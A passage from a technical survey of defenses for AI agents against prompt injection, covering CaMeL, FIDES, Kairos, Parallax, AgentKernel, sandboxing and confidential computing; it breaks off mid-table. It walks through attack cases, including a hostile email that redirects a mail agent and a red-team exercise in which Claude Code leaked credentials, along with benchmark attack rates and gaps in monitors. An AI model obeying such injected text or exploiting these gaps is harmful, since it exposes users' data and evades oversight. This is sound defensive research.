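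Willison described his own proposal as "pretty bad". It complicates the software, and a single bug that leaks text to the privileged model undoes the protection. The protection also depends on the user's request being trustworthy, so it can fail if someone tricks the user into pasting hostile text into the request. A manipulated summary can still mislead the user, for example by persuading them to copy private data into an attacker's web page.

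In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed out a flaw that Willison had missed. In their example, a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document he requested, and says that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The privileged model plans the task correctly and has the quarantined model extract the address. Anyone who can put text in the notes can make the quarantined model return a different address, and the assistant then follows the steps the user wanted but sends the document to that address.

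### How CaMeL tracks values

Debenedetti and colleagues' system, CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), keeps Willison's two models and records the history of every value that passes between them. The privileged model reads only the user's request and writes the whole plan, before any tool runs, as a program in a restricted version of Python. A custom interpreter executes the program and makes the tool calls. The program can call the quarantined model as a function and require its answer in a particular format, such as an email address.

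As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues explain in *CaMeLoT* (2026), each value has two tags. *Sources* records where the value came from, and *Readers* records who may see it. When the program computes a new value from old ones, the interpreter derives the new value's tags from the old values' tags. Each tool can have a policy, a short Python function that the interpreter runs before every call to that tool. The function receives the requested call, its arguments and their tags, and returns "allowed" or "denied" with a reason.

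CaMeL calls these tags capabilities, but unlike Hardy's, they do not grant the right to use anything. A tag only describes a value, and the policy determines whether a call may go ahead. The tags are closer to the ring number that Multics stored with each address.

If the worker types "Summarise this week's supplier emails and send the summary to Dana", the planner might write:

```python
emails = search_mail(folder="suppliers", since="Monday")
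summary = query_quarantined_llm("Summarise these emails", emails)
dana = find_colleague("Dana")
send_mail(recipient=dana, body=summary)
```

The company could protect the mail tool with this policy:

```python
def send_mail_policy(recipient, body):
    if is_trusted(recipient):
        return Allowed()
    if recipient in readers(body):
        return Allowed()
    return Denied("This recipient needs the user's approval.")
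```

The policy permits a message if the address comes from a trusted source or if the recipient is already allowed to read the contents. Suppose the week's emails came from several suppliers, and only the sender and recipient of each email may read it. The tags then change as follows.

| Line | Value | Sources | Readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `emails` | The suppliers | For each email, its sender and the worker |
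| 2 | `summary` | The suppliers, through the quarantined reader | The worker |
| 3 | `dana` | The worker's request and the company directory | Everyone in the company |
| 4 | The message | `dana` as recipient, `summary` as body | Policy check: allowed |

The summary draws on every email, so only someone allowed to read all of them may read it. Only the worker is, so Dana isn't a permitted reader. The call still passes because her address comes from the worker's request and the directory, which the policy trusts. The policy treats the worker's request for her to see the summary as permission.

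The hostile email enters at line 1 as text in a variable. At line 2 it may well mislead the quarantined reader, but the reader has no tools, and its output goes into `summary`, which the interpreter never runs as code. The planner wrote all four lines before anyone opened the mailbox, and the attacker cannot add more. None of the lines looks for bank details or writes to an outside address.

The attacker can still change what Dana reads. The summary may arrive empty or contain a false account number, and the policy will allow it either way. A plan may also contain branches and loops. If a branch depends on the reader's answer, the attacker can influence which route the program takes, but only among the routes the planner wrote.

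The tags become more important if the worker asks the assistant to send the summary to "whoever Acme names as our new contact". Line 3 then uses the quarantined reader to find the address in the suppliers' emails, so the address comes from the suppliers and fails the policy's first test. If a hostile supplier has inserted its own address, the message also fails the second test, because that supplier isn't allowed to read the other suppliers' emails. The interpreter blocks the message or asks the worker to approve it. It would do the same if the address were really Acme's. A summary based only on the hostile supplier's own emails would pass the second test, but it would reveal only what that supplier had written.

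Willison notes a privacy benefit. Because the planner never receives tool results, a company could use a powerful cloud model for planning and run a smaller reader on its own machines. The cloud provider would see the worker's request but none of the mail.

However, the planner must write the program without seeing any of the data, so it cannot handle requests such as "do whatever is on the list in Julia's email". Someone must also write and maintain the policies, and agents with these defenses complete fewer tasks and use more tokens than unprotected ones. The tags also work only if one interpreter handles every value, which is harder to arrange when several agents share the work.

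### Checking the plan before it runs

CaMeL checks tool calls against its policies one at a time, but Nikolaou and colleagues point out that some rules concern the whole plan. A company's security team might require an agent to get approval before it disconnects a machine from the network, or to resolve or escalate every incident ticket it opens. The second rule is especially hard for CaMeL to enforce, because an agent breaks it by failing to act, and CaMeL's checks run only when the agent calls a tool.

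Their extension, CaMeLoT, takes advantage of the fact that a CaMeL plan is a complete program before any tool runs. It converts the program into a finite-state machine, a diagram of all the points the program can reach and the moves between them. A standard verification tool called a model checker then tests every path against rules such as

AG(call_send_direct_message ⇒ recipient_trusted),

where AG means "on all paths, at every point". If a path breaks a rule, the model checker returns that path, and the planner uses it to repair the program. CaMeLoT treats a loop as able to repeat any number of times, which keeps the machine finite but sometimes leads it to reject a safe plan.

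Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven rules for a security team and seven plans that each broke one of them. CaMeLoT caught all seven plans, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers chose rules that go beyond what CaMeL can express, so the result mainly confirms that CaMeLoT works as designed. CaMeLoT can't replace run-time checks, because some facts, such as who has access to a shared file, may not be known until then. It could fully reproduce 22 of 28 existing CaMeL security policies before run time.

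### FIDES and the price of looking

Microsoft's FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) present in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, keeps the usual agent loop, in which the planner chooses one step at a time. Every piece of data has an integrity label, trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and a confidentiality label, which can be the set of people allowed to read it. The system combines labels with an operation called a join, written ⊔:

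- T ⊔ U = U, so anything derived partly from untrusted data is untrusted;
- {A, B, C} ⊔ {B, C, D} = {B, C}, so only people who may read both inputs may read the result.

The conversation that the planner reads also has a label, which is the join of the labels of everything in it. For integrity, this works like Biba's less strict rule, so an ordinary agent would lose the right to take important actions as soon as it opened a supplier's email.

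FIDES avoids this by hiding data selectively. When a tool returns something that would make the conversation's label more restrictive, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool or to an isolated model. It can also inspect the contents, but they then become part of the conversation and change its label. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as the main difference from CaMeL, where the plan cannot depend on tool results.

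Before each tool call, FIDES compares the labels with limits set by the tool's policy. For labels x and y, let x ⊑ y mean that y is at least as restrictive as x. Let ℓ be the label of the decision to call the tool, and ℓ_i the label of its i-th argument. With limits π and π_i, the call goes ahead only if

ℓ ⊑ π and ℓ_i ⊑ π_i for every i.

Two policies cover most cases. The trusted-action policy requires the label T on the decision to call the tool and on any argument that matters. The permitted-flow policy requires every recipient to be among the readers of the data. Permitted flow alone doesn't prevent an injection from influencing the agent, but it limits what the injection can leak. Kolluri and colleagues let a tool that sends data out satisfy either policy, and the mail policy in the CaMeL example has the same form.

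For the supplier emails, FIDES would store the untrusted text in variables, have the isolated model write the summary into another variable, and send that variable to Dana. The decision to send and the choice of recipient are both trusted, so the call passes even though the body is untrusted. A stricter policy that also required a trusted body would keep a false account number from reaching Dana, but it would block every summary of outside mail.

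FIDES can also handle some requests that depend on what an email contains. Suppose the worker asks the assistant to check for a meeting request and, if there is one, add it to the calendar. The planner can ask the isolated model a yes-or-no question and inspect only the answer. FIDES adds the type of the answer to its label, so a policy can accept an untrusted yes or no while refusing untrusted free text. A yes or no can carry very little of a hostile instruction, but an attacker who influences the answer could still get an invoice approved, so the policy has to depend on what the answer decides.

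Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, with attacks hidden in the data the agent reads. Their main tests used OpenAI's GPT-4o and compared FIDES with a basic agent that tracks labels but hides nothing. The last four columns show the share of tasks completed without an attack.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
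|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no policy checks | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic, with checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, no policy checks | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES, with checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The policy checks stop the remaining successful attacks. Without them, FIDES did no better than asking the model to discard unnecessary tools at the start, a much simpler defense that let through 20 attacks. Hiding data in variables mainly lets the agent keep working under the checks. With the checks on, FIDES's task completion rate was about 8 percentage points higher on average than the basic agent's, and 16 points higher when both used o1, a stronger reasoning model. The basic agent did better on travel tasks, because the policy allows many travel tools to run after the agent has read untrusted text, as long as no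 confidential data leaks.

The zeros depend on how Costa and colleagues counted. AgentDojo's own scoring recorded 20 successful attacks against the basic agent with checks and 3 against FIDES with checks. The researchers inspected these cases and excluded them all. In some, the policy had blocked the action or deliberately allowed it. In others, the attack changed some text without changing the agent's steps or leaking anything confidential. The false account number in Dana's summary would belong to this last group.

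The labels also helped FIDES. The researchers marked a field as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it, so the labels relied on advance knowledge of where attacks could appear. A real company would have to work this out for itself, and one banking task shows how easily it could make a mistake. The user asks the agent to change a password if it finds a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the description of an untrusted transaction from the planner but showed its amount, which had a trusted label. The planner classified the transaction as suspicious because the amount was high and changed the password, which broke no policy. But whoever sends a payment chooses its amount as well as its description, so an outsider could trigger the change.

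FIDES guarantees explicit secrecy, which covers the data the agent passes to its tools but not what an observer can infer from which tools it calls. For example, if the agent pays a supplier early only when the company's balance is high, the supplier can infer this from an early payment. Preventing such inferences would mean forbidding the agent to call almost any publicly visible tool after it reads confidential data, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive.

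Kolluri and colleagues built a successor, Prudentia, whose planner has access to the labels and policies and can take them into account. It can also prompt the user to endorse a piece of untrusted data. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten separate actions. On AgentDojo, endorsement and better planning together cut human approvals by a factor of up to 1.9 compared with FIDES. But an endorsement has wider effects than an approval. If the user misses a hostile line in the email, the agent will treat that line as trusted too.

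CaMeL, FIDES and Prudentia all require some trust in a language model. Kolluri and colleagues list the planner's model among the trusted components, alongside the user and the code of the tools. These designs protect the planner from hostile text but do not treat the planner itself as hostile.

### Assuming the model is already compromised

Fokou (2026), in *PARALLAX*, does make that assumption. In his design, the process that runs the model cannot access files or run tools, and it can use the network only to contact the model's provider and a separate engine process. The engine holds the tools and the validator that checks each proposed action. An attacker with complete control of the model could therefore only submit proposals to the engine.

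The validator has four tiers:

- The first applies written rules that allow or deny particular actions on particular files, or send them to a later tier.
- The second combines 37 hand-written patterns for dangerous commands with a small trained classifier, and blocks the action if the patterns or a confident classifier flag it.
- The third asks a separate language model to judge the action, up to 100 times a day by default.
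- The fourth asks the user, and refuses the action if no answer arrives within five minutes.

Labels on sensitive data stay with the data from one action to the next, so the validator can detect when the contents of a password file are about to leave the machine. The engine also saves a copy of a file before changing or deleting it, in case a bad action gets through.

Fokou tested this design by removing the model and submitting harmful tool calls directly to the engine. The default configuration blocked all but three of 280 cases (98.9%) across nine categories of attack, with no false positives. A maximum-security configuration blocked all 280. The method is sensible because the result doesn't depend on how well any particular model resists persuasion. But Fokou is an independent researcher who designed the system, built it and ran the test himself, so the figures need confirmation from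 someone with no stake in them. Even if they were confirmed, Anderson's objection to testing by attack would still apply.

The figures are also weak evidence for fixed rules in particular, because the system that produced them includes a trained classifier and a language model. If no written rule covers an action, Parallax sends it to the second tier, which can allow it if neither the patterns nor the classifier flags it. An action can therefore run without a rule that permits it, which departs from the principle of fail-safe defaults. Parallax does follow the principle when a tier has an error, because it then blocks the action.

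The model in the validator's third tier receives the proposed action and its contents but not the user's request, so it cannot check whether the worker asked the mail assistant to send the message. Parallax could stop the bank details from leaving the company if they were labeled restricted, but this would have the same drawback as Bell and LaPadula's rule.

Fokou's design, Parallax, depends on the model's process being unable to reach anything except through the engine. Parallax tests this each time it starts by having the model's process try to write a file, read a file, contact an unauthorised network address and look inside the engine's process. If any of these attempts succeeds, Parallax does not run.

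## The case for isolating the whole agent

Parallax checks every tool call, but when a call runs a program that the agent has just written, Parallax inspects only the command that starts it, not which files the program opens or which computers it contacts. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) argues that a check on tool calls gives complete mediation only if the agent has no other way to act, which the check itself can't ensure. It adds that many such checks need a modified harness, which rules out closed-source agents and requires re-establishing the guarantee after every update.

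People who favor isolation treat the model, the harness, the tools, the memory and every process the agent starts as one untrusted unit. They put a boundary around the unit and check only its effects on the outside world, such as a changed file or a message to another computer. A tool call and a script that do the same thing look the same at the boundary. The check doesn't depend on whether the effect results from a hostile email, a fault in the model's training or an honest mistake.

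Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an attack that little besides isolation would have stopped. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work but included an instruction to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude Code sent them in 24 of 25 runs. The instruction hierarchy and a reviewer that compares each action with the user's request offer little protection here, because both rely on the user's message expressing what the user wants. Anthropic concludes that only the environment could have prevented the loss, by keeping the credentials out of the agent's reach and blocking the connection.

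### Mechanisms, from weakest to strongest

A program opens files, starts other programs and uses the network by making system calls, which are requests to the operating system's kernel. Sandboxes differ in what handles these calls and in how much of the host machine's kernel the agent's code can reach.

The lightest sandboxes restrict an ordinary process. On Linux, seccomp limits which system calls a process may make, and Landlock limits which files and network connections it may use. Namespaces give the process its own view of the files, the network and the other running programs. noze's *Agent harness and sandbox* puts all three at the bottom of its list of isolation levels, because the process still shares the host's kernel. A container combines namespaces with its own set of files and limits on memory and processor time. It is easier to package and move, but it also shares the host's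 kernel.

gVisor, an open-source project from Google, puts a second kernel in between. Its main component, the Sentry, is an ordinary program that answers the container's system calls itself. When the Sentry needs the host's kernel, for example to read a disk, it makes a heavily restricted call, as Docker explains in its comparison of sandboxes.

A small virtual machine, or microVM, has its own kernel, and the processor keeps the microVM's memory separate from the host's. Amazon's Firecracker runs each microVM under a monitor program that provides only a few simulated devices. If the agent's code takes over the kernel inside the microVM, it still has to break through that monitor or the virtualization code in the host's kernel.

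| Mechanism | What answers the agent's system calls | TCB for protecting the host |
|---|---|---|
| Process restrictions | The host's kernel, after filtering | The host's kernel and the program that sets the restrictions |
| Container | The host's kernel | The host's kernel and the container software |
| gVisor | The Sentry | The Sentry and the host's kernel, which the agent cannot call directly |
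| MicroVM | The microVM's own kernel | The processor, the monitor program and the host's kernel, mainly its virtualization code |

Even a strong isolation mechanism can leave an agent with access to too much. *A field guide to sandboxes for AI* (nicolas-dorriere.fr) distinguishes the boundary, which an attacker has to cross, from the policy, which determines what code inside may touch. An agent in a microVM with the company's whole mail archive and an open network connection can leak the archive without crossing the boundary.

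### What the makers of agents use

Anthropic uses a different isolation mechanism for each of its three main products. In the claude.ai chat service, Claude runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, and the files last only for the session. Claude Code runs on the user's machine and restricts processes with Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap, a namespace tool, on Linux. The agent may read files and write inside the project folder, but it has no network access by default. This sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%, because the agent no longer has to ask about actions that the sandbox confines. Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for office work, runs code in a full virtual machine. Its users are less likely to understand a command they are asked to approve, so Anthropic wanted a boundary that did not depend on their judgement.

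The first version of Cowork came close to isolating the whole agent. The loop that runs the model was inside a virtual machine that could reach only a folder chosen by the user and Claude's own settings folder. No component outside the virtual machine could grant an exception. Claude Code does have such a component. This privileged process decides for each command whether the sandbox applies, and a persuasive prompt injection or a tired user can get it to run a command outside the sandbox.

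Anthropic later moved Cowork's loop onto the host, because the product became unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start. It also moved the local connectors that give the agent extra tools, partly because some had to reach programs on the host. Anthropic considers the effect of moving the loop minimal, since the virtual machine still confines the code the agent runs. But the loop and the connectors now have to behave correctly without that boundary, which enlarges the TCB.

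Isolation also makes the agent harder for defenders to monitor. Companies often install software that checks their computers for signs of an attack, and Cowork's virtual machine appears to this software as a single process whose contents it cannot inspect. Anthropic lets administrators collect logs afterwards but concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring.

Docker's own product for coding agents runs each agent in a separate microVM. Kubernetes' *Build Agents in a Safer Environment* describes an interface for running agents on a cluster, with a choice between gVisor and Kata Containers, which runs containers inside lightweight virtual machines. The gVisor project's *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)* (Perot and Chen, 2026) shows three agents communicating from separate gVisor sandboxes. The language models also run locally in a gVisor sandbox, so the agents don't depend on an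 outside provider.

### How Kairos holds an effect until it can judge it

Hempel and colleagues point out that isolation determines where someone can stop an agent's effects but not which effects to stop. Their system, Kairos, runs an unmodified agent in a microVM with three channels to the outside: one for files, one for the network, and one for the user's task and the agent's answer. A monitor on the host controls these channels and provides three guarantees, whatever the agent does:

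1. Every effect passes the monitor before it leaves the microVM.
2. An effect stays reversible until the monitor releases it.
3. If the monitor refuses an effect, nobody outside ever observes it.

The stated trusted computing base consists of the isolation layer, the monitor and the host. The guarantees assume that these work correctly, that the agent has no other channel, and that the model provider does not collude with the attacker. The agent sends the model's input to the provider, and Kairos records this traffic but does not block it. Running the model inside the microVM would remove the assumption about the provider.

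Anderson also required a monitor small enough to verify. Hempel and colleagues list this as an assumption, but their prototype uses the host's file-system code and a general-purpose web proxy, and they don't report verifying either.

Most monitors have to allow or refuse an action as soon as the agent proposes it, but Kairos can also defer the decision. If the agent changes a file, Kairos applies the change to a copy that only the agent can see. If the agent sends a request that would change something elsewhere, Kairos holds the request and gives the agent a stand-in reply so that it can continue. When the agent requests information, it needs the real answer, so Kairos allows or refuses such requests before they are sent.

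Hempel and colleagues give the example of an agent that follows an outsider's setup guide and installs a script that runs whenever someone saves a version of the code. Many projects use such scripts, so blocking them all would break legitimate work. Kairos holds the change and lets the agent continue. When the agent saves a version, the script runs and tries to send out a private key. Kairos blocks the transfer and, because of this attempt, discards the script too. It then has to notify the agent, because the agent's memory still contains steps that have been undone.

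For each effect e, let G(e) be the values that steer it, such as a recipient or a command, and let T be the values that the agent has received from trusted sources. Let ℓ(e) be the highest sensitivity of the data in e, and c(e) the highest sensitivity that its destination may receive. The monitor then

- refuses e if an explicit rule forbids it;
- releases e if every value in G(e) matches a value in T, and ℓ(e) ≤ c(e);
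- defers e in all other cases.

A "decision oracle", which can be a person or a separate language model, decides what happens to the deferred effects. It is given the user's task, the agent's earlier actions and the origin of each questionable value. It cannot override a refusal. Hostile text can mislead the oracle, but the three guarantees don't depend on its judgment, because even a wrong decision has to go through the monitor.

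These results come from running GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, on AgentDojo, the benchmark that Costa and colleagues used for FIDES. Progent restricts tool calls with a policy that a language model derives from the user's task.

| Defense | Successful attacks | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 82.7% | 59.8% |
| Progent | 11.5% | 78.2% | 57.6% |
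| CaMeL | 0.2% | 38.0% | 40.7% |
| Kairos | 2.7% | 85.1% | 69.5% |

When Hempel and colleagues made Kairos refuse everything it would have deferred, the attack success rate did not change measurably, but the agent completed only 42.7% of tasks when it was not under attack. The fixed policy therefore provided nearly all the security, and the oracle roughly doubled the useful work. The comparison is somewhat unfair to CaMeL and Progent, because all the systems ran without a person to approve blocked actions and only Kairos had a language model to approve them instead.

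Kairos did worse on harder tests. On open-ended tasks, where the agent discovers the next step as it goes, attacks succeeded in 1.7% of cases, but the agent completed only 37.1% of tasks under attack, compared with 55.5% with no defense. Holding several effects in one task caused most of that drop. When an attacker rewrote its injections over six rounds, 8.8% of attacks succeeded, slightly more than the 7.7% published for Progent. The successful attacks exploited tasks in which the user tells the agent to follow a document, because the oracle then treats the document's instructions as the user's own.

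These figures measure the policy and the oracle, not the microVM. AgentDojo's tools exist only in simulation, so Hempel and colleagues used an adapter that reported each tool's name and arguments to the monitor. A real boundary carries only file operations and network requests, which make it harder to tell what the agent is doing. They tested the boundary itself only for speed, and it added about two milliseconds per operation.

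### Linking the purpose of a tool call to its system calls

Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTKERNEL*, try to supply the meaning that a boundary lacks. A check on a tool call's arguments, they argue, cannot control what the tool's code does once it is running. A check on system calls can, but it can't distinguish writing a file for the user from writing the same file because of a poisoned memory. Their design, AgentKernel, uses the first check to set the limits for the second:

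1. Fixed rules compare the tool call with the agent's permissions and with the tool's own declaration of what it needs.
2. If the rules cannot settle an ambiguous or high-impact call, a language model judges whether it fits the user's goal, and may ask a person.
3. AgentKernel converts the result into a list of permitted files and network addresses.
4. Before the tool starts, a privileged program installs this list in the host's kernel through eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small checking programs inside the kernel.
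5. The list applies to the tool and every process it starts, and AgentKernel pauses any process that violates it.

After the tool finishes, AgentKernel compares the record of its actions with the agent's stated plan. This can expose an action that appears as completed in the model's output but never happened.

The agent's permissions are an intersection,

S_eff = S_dev ∩ S_ops ∩ S_ctx,

where the three sets are what the developer, the operator and the current context allow. An action needs permission from all three, so a careless operator cannot grant something that the developer ruled out.

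For the mail assistant, the list might allow one folder of supplier emails and a connection to the mail server. If a compromised summarising tool started a second program to contact another computer, the kernel would stop it. But the summary for Dana and the stolen bank details would both use the permitted connection to the mail server. Only the checks before the tool starts, or a separate check on the message, could distinguish the two.

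AgentKernel also filters what the agent reads and labels what it remembers, so it controls more than the agent's outward effects. Its TCB is therefore large, and includes a central registry of agent identities, the local security software, three adapters for the model, tools and storage, the host kernel's eBPF system and the cryptography. Zou and colleagues explicitly do not claim that it is small. They have not formally verified the design, and they support it with argument rather than experiments. Whoever deploys AgentKernel must ensure that the agent has no way around the adapters, such as its own password.

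### Keeping credentials outside

If an agent holds a password and leaks it once, a thief can use it from another computer, where none of the checks apply. Cowork therefore keeps the user's credentials in the host's secure store and gives the virtual machine a limited token for each session, which Anthropic can revoke separately.

He and Yu (2026), in *Sovereign Execution Broker*, apply the same idea to agents that manage cloud systems. In their example, an agent wants to open a port in a firewall, so that a new service can receive traffic. The agent has no credentials that could change the firewall. It proposes the change to a separate approval system, which checks it and signs a certificate naming the exact operation, target and parameters. The agent takes the certificate to the broker, which makes the change only if

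- the signature is valid and the request matches the certificate;
- the certificate has not expired, and nobody has revoked it or used it before;
- the company's policy is still the one under which the approval system signed;
- the firewall has not changed too much since then;
- the cloud provider or the broker itself can enforce every limit in the certificate.

The broker then obtains a temporary credential for that one operation and records the outcome. It checks again just before it acts because a certificate is only the stored result of a check, and Saltzer and Schroeder warned against relying on stored results.

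He and Yu prove that an untrusted agent cannot change a production system without a valid certificate. Like Bhattarai and Vu's theorem, the proof depends heavily on its assumptions, which are that the agent has no other credentials and that the cloud provider rejects every change that does not come through the broker. In tests, the broker rejected all of the invalid requests, 1,000 for each of nine kinds of fault, and it typically added 28 milliseconds to a change in Kubernetes and 137 milliseconds to one in Amazon's cloud. The tests show that the broker performs its checks, but they can't show whether a particular company has closed every other route to its production system. He and Yu acknowledge that closing those routes is complicated in an older system.

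The broker does not check whether an approved change is wise. Also, if it fails, none of the agents can make changes, so a company needs several copies of it.

### Comparing sandboxes

Two products called sandboxes can protect quite different things. *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, by the developer georgebuilds, divides sandboxing into seven layers and scores each one separately. The examples below come from its scoring guide, *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*.

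| Layer | Weaker mechanism and score | Stronger mechanism and score |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Compute isolation | Plain container, 2 | MicroVM, 4 |
| 2. Resource limits | Time-limited sessions, 2 | Fixed allocation to a virtual machine, 4 |
| 3. Filesystem boundary | Full access to the user's files, 0 | Fresh system for each session, 4 |
| 4. Network boundary | Proxy that a program can ignore, 1 | No network device, 4 |
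| 5. Credentials | All credentials visible, 0 | Credentials added by an outside proxy, 4 |
| 6. Action governance | List of banned commands, 1 | Agent can only declare what it wants, 3 |
| 7. Observability and audit | Start and stop times, 1 | Full record of activity, 3 |

Enforcement strength runs from 0 to 4. A score of 0 means that nothing enforces the restriction, and 1 means that the agent's code can evade it. At 2, separate software enforces the restriction, but an operator can loosen it during the session. At 3, the kernel enforces it and nobody can loosen it until the session ends. At 4, the protected resource is either absent from the sandbox or isolated by hardware.

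The score therefore depends on both how much of the host the agent can reach and whether an operator can loosen the restriction. A process under seccomp or Landlock scores 3, higher than a plain container and the same as gVisor, even though gVisor exposes much less of the host's kernel.

Separate scores for each layer show where a product is weak. E2B, a cloud service that runs agents in Firecracker microVMs, gets 4 for compute isolation but 1 for credentials, because the agent can read them. georgebuilds says the most common arrangement is a strong virtual machine with an open network and exposed credentials, and calls it "a false sense of security". The suggested remedy is to combine products, using the one with the best score at each layer. This assumes that the products work together without opening a gap between them, which the scores don't measure.

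The taxonomy is a first version awaiting outside review, and its scores can be debated. It gives Claude Code a 3 for compute isolation, but its rules cap any sandbox with an escape hatch at 1. Anthropic describes a process that can run commands outside the sandbox, which seems to be such an escape hatch.

### The supplier's email inside a sandbox

Suppose the company runs the mail assistant in a microVM and copies in only this week's supplier emails. The microVM can connect only to the model's provider and to a broker that sends mail, and the mailbox password stays outside. If the hostile email completely persuades the model, the agent may search for the bank details and write a script to upload them, but it will find neither the details nor a route to the attacker's computer. The protection therefore doesn't depend on how the model interprets the email.

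The assistant still has to send one message. If the worker names Dana and the policy trusts the company directory, Kairos would release a message to Dana's address without consulting the oracle. If the outside address appears only in the supplier's email, Kairos would defer the message, and the oracle should detect that the worker never asked for it. Kairos would also defer a message to "whoever Acme names as our new contact", and the oracle would have to base its decision partly on text that an attacker may have written.

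Isolation helps much less if the assistant's job is to answer suppliers, because a reply that reveals a competitor's prices leaves by the same route as any other reply. Kairos recognises sensitive data by matching text, so it could catch such a reply if the company had labelled the prices as sensitive and the assistant copied them exactly, but not if the assistant rounded them or wrote them out in words. Anthropic reached a similar conclusion after an outsider showed that Cowork could leak files through a website that its network rules correctly allowed. It now treats permitting a site as permitting everything an agent can do there.

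The false account number also gets through, because Kairos, like CaMeL and FIDES, lets a message with an untrusted body go to a trusted recipient. Holding it gives the oracle more time to detect a problem, but nobody can recall the message once it is released.

The agent also sends the supplier emails out of the microVM to the model's provider with every request. The company could run the model on its own machine, as Perot and Chen do. Even then, whoever controls the host can read the emails in its memory, because an ordinary virtual machine protects the host from the agent but not the reverse.

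## The case for trust rooted in hardware

A company that runs its mail assistant on a rented server puts its emails on a machine that the cloud provider controls. The provider runs the hypervisor, the software that creates and manages virtual machines, so one of the provider's engineers, or an intruder who has taken over the host, could copy the emails while the assistant works on them. Encrypting the disk and the network connection does not prevent this, because the data is unencrypted in memory while the processor uses it.

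The model's developer has the same worry about its weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone who copies them has the model. Developers mostly rely on contracts and cloud providers' compliance certificates. As Asad, McClurg and Andrade (2026) point out in *C8s*, neither can stop an insider with enough access. People who favor trust rooted in hardware want the processor itself to block the operator's access.

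In principle, homomorphic encryption lets any computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. But Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, put its overhead at up to 10,000 times, and the encryption does not reveal whether the operator has tampered with the calculation. They conclude that only special hardware is practical for language models at present.

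### Taking a right away from the inner ring

Cloud servers rank code by privilege as Multics did, with the hypervisor above the guest's operating system and the operating system above its programs. A guest's own software cannot protect it from the hypervisor. If the guest encrypts its memory, for example, the hypervisor can read the key from that same memory. Adding more privilege rings would not help either, because the cloud operator would still control the innermost one.

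A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a region that the processor is meant to protect even from the machine's operating system and operator. The hypervisor still starts the guest, gives it processor time and can shut it down, but the processor stops the hypervisor from reading the guest's memory or changing it undetected. The guest therefore depends on the hypervisor for availability, but not for secrecy or integrity. The guest gains no power over the host, so the virtual machine still confines the agent inside it. A TEE can therefore protect a guest and its host from each other, which nested rings cannot do.

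Intel's SGX protects a single program, in a region called an enclave. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, known as a confidential virtual machine. Chrapek and colleagues found TDX considerably easier to use, because it runs ordinary Linux and unmodified AI software. But its trusted computing base is larger, because it includes the guest's entire operating system. NVIDIA's confidential GPUs work only with confidential virtual machines, so anyone who needs a GPU has to accept the larger base. By September 2025, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud were both renting out NVIDIA's H100 as a confidential GPU.

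### A confidential request, step by step

Suppose the company rents a server with TDX and one H100, and runs both the mail assistant and its model there. The model's developer has supplied encrypted weights and will release the key only to a machine it has checked. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes the GPU's part in what follows, and *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes Intel's.

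1. The hypervisor loads the company's virtual machine. Meanwhile the TDX module, a trusted Intel component, computes a hash of the image, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the image. This is measured boot, which records what the hypervisor loaded without judging it. The GPU separately boots its own firmware, and runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed.
2. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys that the hypervisor never has, and detects attempts to alter the contents.
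3. The developer sends a random number, so that nobody can answer with an old report. The processor produces a report containing this number, the hash of the image and a hash of the TDX module, and protects it with a code that depends on a secret hardware key. A special SGX enclave checks the code and signs the report. Anyone can then check the signed version, called a quote.
4. The GPU's driver, which runs inside the virtual machine, agrees on a secret key with the GPU. The GPU supplies its own signed report of its firmware and settings. The signing key has been in the chip since manufacture, and no software can read it.
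5. A verification service checks the signatures and compares both reports with known good values.
6. If everything matches, the developer sends the decryption key into the virtual machine, which decrypts the weights.
7. The worker's request arrives over an encrypted connection that ends inside the virtual machine. The driver encrypts the data for the GPU and puts it in a bounce buffer, an area of memory that the GPU is allowed to read. The GPU fetches the data, decrypts it in its own protected memory and runs the model. The answer returns the same way.

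Attestation means checking a machine's hardware and software before trusting it with secrets. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, this check typically happens once, at startup, so it does not delay individual requests.

The worker's computer also needs to verify that its connection ends inside the checked virtual machine. Otherwise the operator could show it a valid quote from one machine and connect it to another. In the design Asad and colleagues describe, the TEE that receives requests creates the connection's key, and its attestation report covers the public half of that key. Another machine cannot present the same key together with a valid report.

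The hypervisor can access the bounce buffer, so only encryption protects the data there. Each message carries a tag that no longer matches if anyone changes the contents. The sender and receiver also keep separate counts of the messages, and the count affects the encryption, so an old message fails to decrypt if an attacker sends it again. A newer standard, TDISP, would let the GPU reach the virtual machine's memory directly over an encrypted link, but both the processor and the GPU must support it.

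### What Hopper and Blackwell encrypt

Hopper is the GPU generation that includes the H100. Its successor, Blackwell, includes the B200.

| Location of the data | Hopper H100 | Blackwell B200 |
|---|---|---|
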